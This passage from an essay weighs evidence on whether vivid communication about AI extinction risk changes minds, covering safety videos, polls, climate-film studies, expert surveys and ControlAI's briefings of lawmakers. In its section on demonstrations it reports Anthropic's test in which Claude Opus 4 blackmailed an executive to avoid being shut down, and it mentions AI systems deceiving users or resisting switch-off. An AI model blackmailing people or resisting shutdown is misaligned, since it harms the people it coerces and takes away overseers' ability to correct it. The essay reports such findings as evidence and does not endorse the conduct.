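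In a December 2025 review, 80,000 Hours put the cost of the first video at about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. It gave 39 cents per hour for the second, though the costs and hours in the same review work out to 42 cents. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to compare costs across the field in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes of viewing per dollar.

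They get this figure by multiplying the minutes people watched by three weights. The first is for the audience, with 1 for a random person and more for someone influential. The second is for how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI risk. The third is for how closely the message matches the one the funder wants, and runs from −1 to 1. A donor who wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

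| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' first video | about 545 |
| 80,000 Hours' second video | about 154 |
| Good AI safety channels, after weighting | 150 to 300 |
| Paying people the world's average income to watch | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advert | 8, or 24 after weighting |

The comparison is biased towards the channels, because their minutes include a bonus for a good audience and most of the alternatives are raw minutes. The results also depend heavily on the weights. One creator replied that Abramovitch and Chen had his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten and had overstated his costs, and that with his own numbers he scored 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch defended the cost estimates. The creator also thought they had overrated podcasts by assuming that people watch a third of each one, when his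 own audience watched about 12%. Even so, video is probably a cheap way to get attention. Mox, which was recruiting video makers for a fellowship, described the opportunity as "attention arbitrage" and used a figure of about 120 minutes per dollar.

These estimates measure only attention. Six hundred minutes could be twenty people who each watched for half an hour or six hundred who left after a minute. The average view of the first 80,000 Hours video covered 29% of it, so a lot of viewers must have missed the ending, which the team considered one of its most emotional parts. Michael Dickens, quoted in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, suspects that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answered that longer videos are much more likely to lead to action. Both could be right if people learn that the problem exists mostly in the first minute but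 change jobs only after watching for much longer.

The 80,000 Hours team guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 with the first video, and the team considers even the higher figure cheap compared with its other programmes. But it says it has no good data on who watches or whether anyone's behaviour changes. When the first video had already reached nearly nine million views, the team said it wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what. For the third video, it built a page that directs people towards more reading, new skills or job openings.

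One commenter on the channel's launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, reported that the video made them more emotional than the text of *AI 2027* did. People who believe in felt understanding would hope for this response, but it is a single comment from someone who had already read the original.

### Did public opinion move?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In August 2024, 51% were more concerned, and in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* appeared, 50% were. The big rise had come earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time and prominent researchers warned publicly about extinction, so we can't tell from the poll how much of the rise came from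 using AI and how much from the warnings.

The flat result in 2025 is also weak evidence about the effect of *AI 2027*. A million visitors would be about 0.4% of American adults even if all of them were American, too few for an ordinary poll to detect a change in their views. Even if ten million views each came from a different American adult, and one viewer in five became more concerned as a result, the national figure would rise by less than one percentage point. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

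A work could have a wider effect through news coverage and conversation, which polls might pick up. By 2026, though, too much else was happening to attribute a change in the polls to one work. Democracy Now! notes that since the release of *The AI Doc*, a series of AI-driven hacks and other incidents has alarmed people who study AI. If Americans were more worried in September than in March, the film would be only one possible reason, and probably not the main one.

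People's priorities are even harder to change than their worries. The AI Futures Project predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup asks in 2027 for the country's most important problem. It pointed out that climate change was at 1%, after decades of campaigning and several famous films. In the summer 2026 poll that Jain reported, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. That is an easier test than Gallup's, and a single poll can't show whether the share had risen.

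### What two climate films did

Harris hopes that *The AI Doc* will be for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, was for climate change. In *The Al Gore Effect*, the economist Jacobsen (2011) measured the earlier film's effect on purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments towards projects that cut emissions. He obtained records of 12,902 purchases from one seller, Carbonfund, and a list of the 1,389 American zip codes where the film was showing.

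He compared changes in purchases because zip codes within ten miles of a cinema showing the film always bought more offsets than those further away. In June and July 2006, the film's first two months, purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere, with estimates ranging from 45% to 63% across his statistical models. The two groups followed the same trend before the release and again a few months after it, so it is hard to think of another cause with the same timing.

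The effect was weaker in August and September and close to zero by October. Carbonfund's offsets usually covered one year, so anyone whose habits had changed would have bought again in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no sign that they did. Carbonfund sent no reminder when an offset ran out, so some buyers may have forgotten, though one might expect people who took the danger seriously to remember.

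The effect was also small. The 50 per cent increase was from a very low base and amounted to 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. Jacobsen's rough estimate for all sellers was 7,280, enough to cancel a year's emissions from the electricity and fuel of some 5,500 households. Based on the average ticket price at the time, the film sold around 3.4 million tickets that summer, or roughly 470 for every extra offset. However, the film never told people to buy offsets. Its closing credits suggested actions such as changing a light bulb and driving less, which Jacobsen had no way to track.

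He also mentions that the share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the planet rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, and he thinks the film may have caused some of this. Fewer than 2% of adults had seen it, so changes in viewers' own beliefs can't explain much of the rise. The film's publicity could explain more, as could ordinary variation between polls.

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which global warming brings on a sudden ice age, had a much bigger audience, about 10% of the American population. Anthony Leiserowitz, a researcher on climate opinion, surveyed the public before and after its release. Afterwards, 83% of people who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to say they would change their behaviour, but he recorded only their intentions, so his study, unlike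 Jacobsen's, isn't evidence that people acted.

Leiserowitz adjusted for demographics and politics, but people already interested in the climate may still have been more likely to see the film. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by only 1.1 points, because a tenth of the population saw it. His 2004 article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, reported a survey taken about three weeks after the release. His later account mentions another survey after four months but gives no results, so it is unclear whether the concern lasted.

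Some of what the viewers had come to believe was wrong. They were more likely than other people to think that global warming could cause a new ice age, and Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* points out that the film's disaster only loosely resembles real warming. Readers who come away from *AI 2027* certain about its dates would be in a similar position.

Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, found that traffic to websites about global warming was unusually high from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their sites on the day of the release and missed the first week of this extra traffic. Anyone making a film about superintelligence would do well to decide what to ask of viewers before the trailer comes out.

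### Should campaigners say "extinction"?

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that people who fear extinction should say so, for four reasons. First, audiences notice when a speaker is talking about a problem he privately considers secondary, and they stop trusting him. Second, people respond better to plain talk than campaigners expect. At one dinner, when other guests brought up terrorists using AI, an elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI, which he thought could be created within three years and could lead to a superintelligence that wipes everyone out. Third, rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Fourth, there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to strange ones.

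The third reason is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how audiences react. If the only adequate remedy is a worldwide halt, someone has to explain what the halt is for. The second reason relies on Soares's meetings, and officials who accept dinner invitations from people worried about AI are not typical. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, extinction was the least persuasive theme. The first reason applies only to people who share his priorities, because a campaigner who mainly fears job losses can honestly talk about those instead.

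Other critics doubt that the wording matters much, because books and films mostly reach people who already agree. Jacobsen quotes Time magazine's complaint that the converted "saw the film and worried more" after *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, and that everyone else went to a pirate film. A columnist for Big Think saw the same pattern with the political documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which very few Republicans watched, and with *The Passion of the Christ*, which left religious audiences more religious.

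Jacobsen found that Gore's film opened mainly in liberal areas, but its effect on purchases was no smaller in conservative ones, and if anything slightly larger. However, the buyers in the conservative areas could have been the few liberals living there.

The complaint probably fits some of the AI works better than others. Nearly everyone at the Harvard talk already took the risk seriously, and people who buy a book with "everyone dies" in the title have presumably considered the possibility. YouTube, however, recommends videos to people who never went looking for them. As the first 80,000 Hours video spread beyond the charity's newsletter readers, a larger share of the people who saw it listed clicked on it. Those who clicked were at least curious, though one commenter on the third video thought it might be too technical for a general audience.

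A film may also be useful when its audience already agrees with it. Many voters in Jain's poll expected extinction but left AI out of their top issues. A film that got even a few of them to act would do something that most of the experiments on arguments weren't designed to do. Gore's film seems to have had this effect for climate change, for about two months.

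## Can AI researchers be moved by argument?

Roher made *The AI Doc* for people who knew nothing about AI. AI researchers are a better test of the theory because they build the systems, so ignorance of computers can't explain their calm. If the theory is right, they already know the facts and lack only the feeling, so a vivid account of the danger should move them even if another dry paper would not.

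### A survey with four readings

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came close to directly testing whether argument can move AI researchers. (P(doom) is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part, about one in ten, were mainly academics. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements, for example that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Then they read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again.

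The vivid text was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner, who expects AGI within a few years and wants America to get there first. The sober text was a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on why people fear that machines will pursue the wrong goals. A third group read Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about other technologies. The comparison group read a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

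None of the texts changed people's answers by a statistically significant amount, though they shifted slightly towards concern. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. One respondent complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating trends, because the same reasoning implies that transistors would eventually shrink below any physically possible size.

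The study was too small to show much more than that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was about 0.85 SD, or roughly one step on his five-step scale, such as from "neutral" to "agree". Asking people both before and after the reading makes smaller differences a little easier to detect. But the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved the public by only a little over 0.2 SD. If Aschenbrenner's excerpt moved experts as much, a comparison of two groups of 22 would have had about a one in ten chance of detecting it. So Field's result makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that experts are harder to move than other people.

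His other findings cast doubt on the idea that experts already have the information. Among the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that staying in operation would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and much of the case for danger rests on it. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, or knew only the name. Many were experts in training models but had never studied why a model might be dangerous.

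Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers (0.23 squared). Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI read about it, and the sample included safety researchers, whose work involves both.

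Some answers do resemble the pattern that campaigners describe. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstated those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They may have meant that the risks deserve attention but less than they get, or just that somebody ought to be concerned.

### Talking to researchers one at a time

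Vael Gates got more encouraging results from conversation. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or a similar conference. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have a reason to stop people switching them off.

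The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that engineers would solve these problems as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch them before release. Many assumed that governments or the leading companies had the problems under control. A vivid description of the danger would not change that last belief. Someone who holds it needs to hear how few people work on safety.

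Five or six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT can't explain these figures, because OpenAI didn't release it until that November. But there was no comparison group, and the AI researchers were answering people who plainly hoped the interviews had mattered. A "lasting effect" could also be a clearer idea of why the argument fails. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that a change in beliefs often doesn't lead to action, even among people whose job is to build AI.

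A conversation may work better than a reading because the speaker can address the listener's actual objection. Thirty of the researchers said at some point that people would never build AGI, and nine of those also gave a date by which it might arrive, apparently later in the conversation. Some of them had probably never thought about the question before, and it may be easier to help someone form an opinion than to change one.

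In a pilot survey, Gates and Burns then asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 2022). They rated a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, highest. They rated work by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which people worried about AI tend to admire, lowest. The respondents wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

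Researchers may like an argument without changing what they do. The results seem to favour campaigns that are technical and leave out frightening material, but readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions existential risk. One guessed that a typical researcher would read it, like it and carry on exactly as before. The public had also found AI Impacts' dummy argument about music compelling.

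Another reader proposed running the survey again with the authors' names swapped, because people may call an idea speculative when it comes from a stranger but deep when it comes from someone they respect. Russell's success in Field's survey could likewise be due to his reputation as a much more eminent computer scientist than Aschenbrenner, or to his calmer text.

### Eight weeks of debate

Perhaps a five-minute reading or a single conversation is too short to change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a much longer discussion in 2022. For four months, specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)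 reports that neither materially changed the other's views.

Critics replied that the superforecasters had spent little time on AI and had heard the case for danger from people who couldn't make it well. So the institute ran a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers, debated eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists, so the debate is better evidence about careful generalists than about AI researchers.

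Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing in an online forum and holding one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the start and the end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
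|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly changed their views. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and not, as far as they could tell, because of anything a sceptic had said.

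Both sides could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. They also agreed on more than the medians suggest. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as the death of half of humanity, and the worried group gave 40%.

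Much of their disagreement was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

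The definition of existential catastrophe was also unusually strict. It required extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or with a tiny economy, for a million years. Humanity living comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not have counted. But the groups still disagreed when asked about a less extreme outcome. They put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 1% and 32%.

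The sceptics also said that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while the worried group said that many things would have to go right for people to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that either list has ten independent items, each with an even chance. If extinction needs all ten, its probability is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1%. If survival needs all ten, the probability of extinction is about 99.9%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics had left the worried group's point out of their summary of the other side, although the worried group had listed it first, so the sceptics may have missed the most important argument despite their hours of reading.

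The participants spent much of their time looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. In one of the best candidates, METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems finds that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this happened would on average have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

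That isn't necessarily stubbornness, because by the rule about averages that Carlsmith used, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%. Seeing something she thought very unlikely could still change her estimate a lot. The sceptics said in 2023 that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. Few such demonstrations existed then, so it would be well worth asking the same people again now.

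### Researchers who changed their minds

The best-known AI researchers to become worried about the technology say that working systems changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he no longer believed that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, as he once had. Bengio also said that ChatGPT and its successor had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He admitted that he had come across the arguments about its dangers years before but had not given them much weight.

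The two men are very good witnesses to what AI can do, but their stories are weak evidence about what persuades researchers, because we hear them only from people who changed their minds. Researchers who tried GPT-4 and felt much as before rarely give interviews about it. Yann LeCun, who shared their award, saw the same systems and, according to Field, still thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

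Both men also explained their change of mind afterward, and people aren't always right about what moved them. Bengio had already heard the arguments when ChatGPT appeared. It may have persuaded him only because he had a theory that gave him reason to be alarmed, and a researcher without one might have seen just an impressive chatbot. If so, arguments that seem to fail may help change people's minds years later, and a follow-up survey after five minutes can't detect that effect.

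Hinton's case fits the theory less well than people sometimes suppose. Unlike Carlsmith, who was alarmed by systems he had seen coming, Hinton had expected decades more and was surprised by new evidence that he was wrong. That evidence would have given him reason to change his estimate even if he had felt nothing.

Surveying researchers in general before and after a new system appears is a fairer way to measure how working systems affect their views. AI Impacts ran surveys in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023. The researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, stayed at 5%. The two surveys didn't question exactly the same people, but the comparison suggests that ChatGPT led many researchers to expect powerful AI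 sooner without making them think it was more dangerous.

### Closed minds or good reasons?

Experts in other subjects are also hard to move. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on a joint project with an opponent, asking whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. So the Forecasting Research Institute's result isn't evidence of unusual resistance to argument about AI.

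People can also be right not to change their minds when they have already taken an argument into account. That may be why none of the self-described experts in Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey raised their estimates. It is harder to defend Field's respondents this way, because so many of them didn't know the basic concepts.

One reader of the debate's results thought the sceptics' resistance counted against the worried side. If a long argument about the future fails to move clever people with excellent forecasting records, he argued, it probably isn't good enough. He added that the worried participants had more to lose by changing their minds, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while the sceptics would lose very little by saying 2% instead of 0.1%.

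That is a serious point, but superforecasters earned their record on a different kind of question. In one large project, questions were open for an average of 214 days, while the extinction question runs to the end of the century. Superforecasters' longer-range forecasts about AI haven't always been accurate. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but that doesn't make them right about extinction.

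A single percentage may also fail to show how an argument has changed someone's view. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. If you know that one side has a star and that three others might, you can be sure of a one in six chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI is like this, because it comes from ignorance rather than chance. A sceptic who listens to arguments for eight weeks might come away thinking that far more could go wrong than she had realised, yet find nothing definite enough to change her percentage.

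A sceptic can support precautions without thinking the risk is high. Several of the sceptics in the debate described themselves as concerned about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. A campaigner could ask such a sceptic on the first day which safety tests she would support, instead of spending eight weeks trying to raise her estimate.

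## What happens when politicians are briefed or shown a demonstration?

At their first meeting with a legislator, ControlAI's staff explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask the legislator to sign a public statement. About half of the British politicians they brief sign, a better response than arguments got from most of the researchers and members of the public in the surveys. It is harder to tell what the signatures have changed.

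### A meeting and a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings she held for ControlAI with British politicians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first meetings, and politicians attended all but 14 of those. About 42% of the first meetings were with MPs and 35% with members of the House of Lords. The rest were with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so its staff approached as many people as they could.

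Many politicians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez gives every party the same message. She expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but their reactions depended more on whether they had a background in computing or a child working in technology than on their party.

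The statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

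When García Martínez first showed the text to some MPs and staff, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026. This supports Soares's view that people respond better to plain talk than campaigners expect, at least among politicians willing to accept a meeting. But signatories commit to less than the word suggests, because they can agree that eminent people are worried about extinction without being worried themselves, and they are asking for regulation, which is much less than a worldwide ban.

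By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, about twice the number on ControlAI's older campaign page. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives that count and reports that 48.5% of the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been first meetings with politicians who had not yet signed, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures. So at least 45 or so politicians probably signed without being persuaded by a meeting.

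Some of the politicians may have signed because their colleagues had. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself as supporters introduced ControlAI to other politicians. This makes the later signatures weaker evidence of belief, since an MP who signs because a friend did may have given superintelligence little thought.

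Emails from voters had much less effect than meetings. British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails with ControlAI's tools, and lgonza credits them with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The meetings produced about one signature for every two politicians. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to meet, which this comparison doesn't count.

The same assessment ranks ControlAI among the fastest of the British campaigns it compares. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Their headline figure includes 32 politicians outside Westminster, whom most of the other campaigns didn't count. Without those 32, ControlAI looks good but not exceptional.

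| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | about 70 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | about 45 |

The two faster campaigns had large advantages over ControlAI. Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, while the People's Pledge started with the support of 61% of the public. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and a subject that few politicians had heard of. Both faster campaigns eventually got at least some of what they wanted, a climate law for Friends of the Earth and a referendum for the People's Pledge.

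ControlAI has mostly reached politicians who can speak publicly about AI but don't have the power to make government decisions. By lgonza's count of official disclosures, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI.

### What the supporters did next

Some of the supporters have done much more than sign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former MP, has led the campaign in the Lords. Hunt, another peer, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international pause. The Lords held two debates in January 2026 that raised the threat from superintelligence. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let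 a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch".

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). It would also require Britain to work towards an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If all of them were among the 93 Westminster signatories of the milder statement, three quarters of those signatories went on to support a ban. Some may have joined after the AI incidents that summer, without any briefing.

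A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without the government's help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, which Parliament scheduled for 13 November. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security. A system that excels only at hacking might fit that definition, so an MP could support the bill while worrying mainly about hackers.

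ControlAI has used the same method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in total, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in Washington, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI staff testified at the hearings, which makes a link to the briefings more plausible than the timing alone would.

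### From aware to champion

People who brief officials sometimes sort them into four levels: aware, convinced, engaged and champion. An aware politician has heard that companies are trying to build something they may be unable to control. A convinced one thinks this is true and serious, an engaged one spends working time on it, and a champion uses her position to get something done about it. One campaigner counted 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the summer of 2026. Most of them had shown only that they were aware or perhaps convinced, and about three were champions.

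The campaigner also claimed that the number who had spoken was doubling every five and a half months. But the count started from a handful in early 2023, and growing from four to 40 in about 40 months means doubling once a year. If it kept doubling yearly, half of Congress would have spoken by the spring of 2029, though such trends seldom stay regular for long.

A politician's public statements don't show clearly which level she has reached. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* quotes one who refused to vote for "the development of skynet". The vote was on stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, and in the same sentence she complained about "destroying federalism". Even if she was serious about Skynet, she could have opposed the measure for her views on states' rights alone. Another politician cited Sutskever's remark about a bunker and concluded that companies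 should build safer AI instead.

The number of champions has probably risen since then. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would ban superintelligence and pause the training of advanced systems until a new federal department had safety rules ready. Neither bill had become law when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* described them. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three other serious proposals, each of which would let a new regulator test advanced models and block dangerous ones.

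Briefings may have prepared some of the sponsors, but Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI, which he runs, had shared a draft ban with congressional offices from both parties, but he doesn't claim that Sanders or Casar used it.

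Even if Congress had many more champions, the president could veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this would be very hard at current levels of concern. One president who took AI seriously could therefore matter more than dozens of legislators.

### Showing instead of telling

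Campaigners have also held exhibitions to show congressional staff what AI can do. Visitors can try a system or watch one misbehave. I know of no study that surveyed visitors before and after, or that checked what the members they work for then did in Congress. The claims that these events work come from people who organise or attend them, so they are at best as reliable as the before-and-after surveys that workshop organisers use, and often less so.

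Some briefings use a laboratory test that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic gave each of several AI models control of an invented company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. One campaigner who regularly briefs European officials uses the test in every presentation and considers it the best available proof that leading models could be dangerous.

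The blackmail demonstration has the strength that anybody can understand it, and the model's motive, avoiding being shut down, is close to what people who worry about superintelligence fear. It also comes from a company with a commercial reason to want its product to look harmless, although critics like Read would say that looking powerful is good for business too.

An official can reasonably object that the researchers set up the scenario so that blackmail was the easiest way out, as they acknowledged. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. But when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of the runs where it said it wasn't. One might expect the opposite if it had only been playing a part. The test shows that a model can choose a harmful way to avoid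 a shutdown, but not that it would do so often in ordinary use or that it could do so without being caught or stopped.

Demonstrations of hacking have a different weakness. The campaigner who relies on the blackmail test found that news of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, helped in meetings with ministers' advisers when the subject was cyberattacks. But the advisers rarely went on to think about losing control of AI, and some asked whether it was all hype.

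### What Joe Biden saw

Joe Biden may be the most powerful person to have seen a demonstration of AI's dangers. In the months before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, he discussed the subject with his cabinet, scientists, technology executives and civil rights groups. He saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard a cloned voice of the kind that software can make from three seconds of speech. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

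During a weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed also watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried before, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled Biden telling him that they couldn't move at the normal pace of government. A meeting to finish the order ran to 70 minutes instead of 30, in a week when Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting and a war in the Middle East.

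The fake pictures and voices seem to have affected the order. Boak and O'Brien report that the fakes led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content. He also wanted to protect older people from callers who imitate a relative's voice. Like Reagan after *WarGames*, he had seen a specific danger and had officials who could act on it.

The film is a weaker case. Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried already, and the White House had begun work on AI before the film came out. An aide talking to reporters just before a signing ceremony also has a strong incentive to tell a good story. The order's most important rule for dangerous AI required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Neither a fake dog nor a cloned voice would suggest that rule, so it more likely came from the months of meetings. Biden had another motive, since he thought the government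 had acted too late on social media.

Biden reportedly felt alarmed and then took real action by signing the order, which is more than most of these interventions have led to. But the order didn't limit how powerful AI could become, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Trump could cancel the order with a signature, while undoing a law would have needed a vote of Congress.

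### What JD Vance read

We know JD Vance's views on AI from both before and after he read *AI 2027*, which is rare for a senior politician. In Paris in February 2025, two months before it was published, he compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

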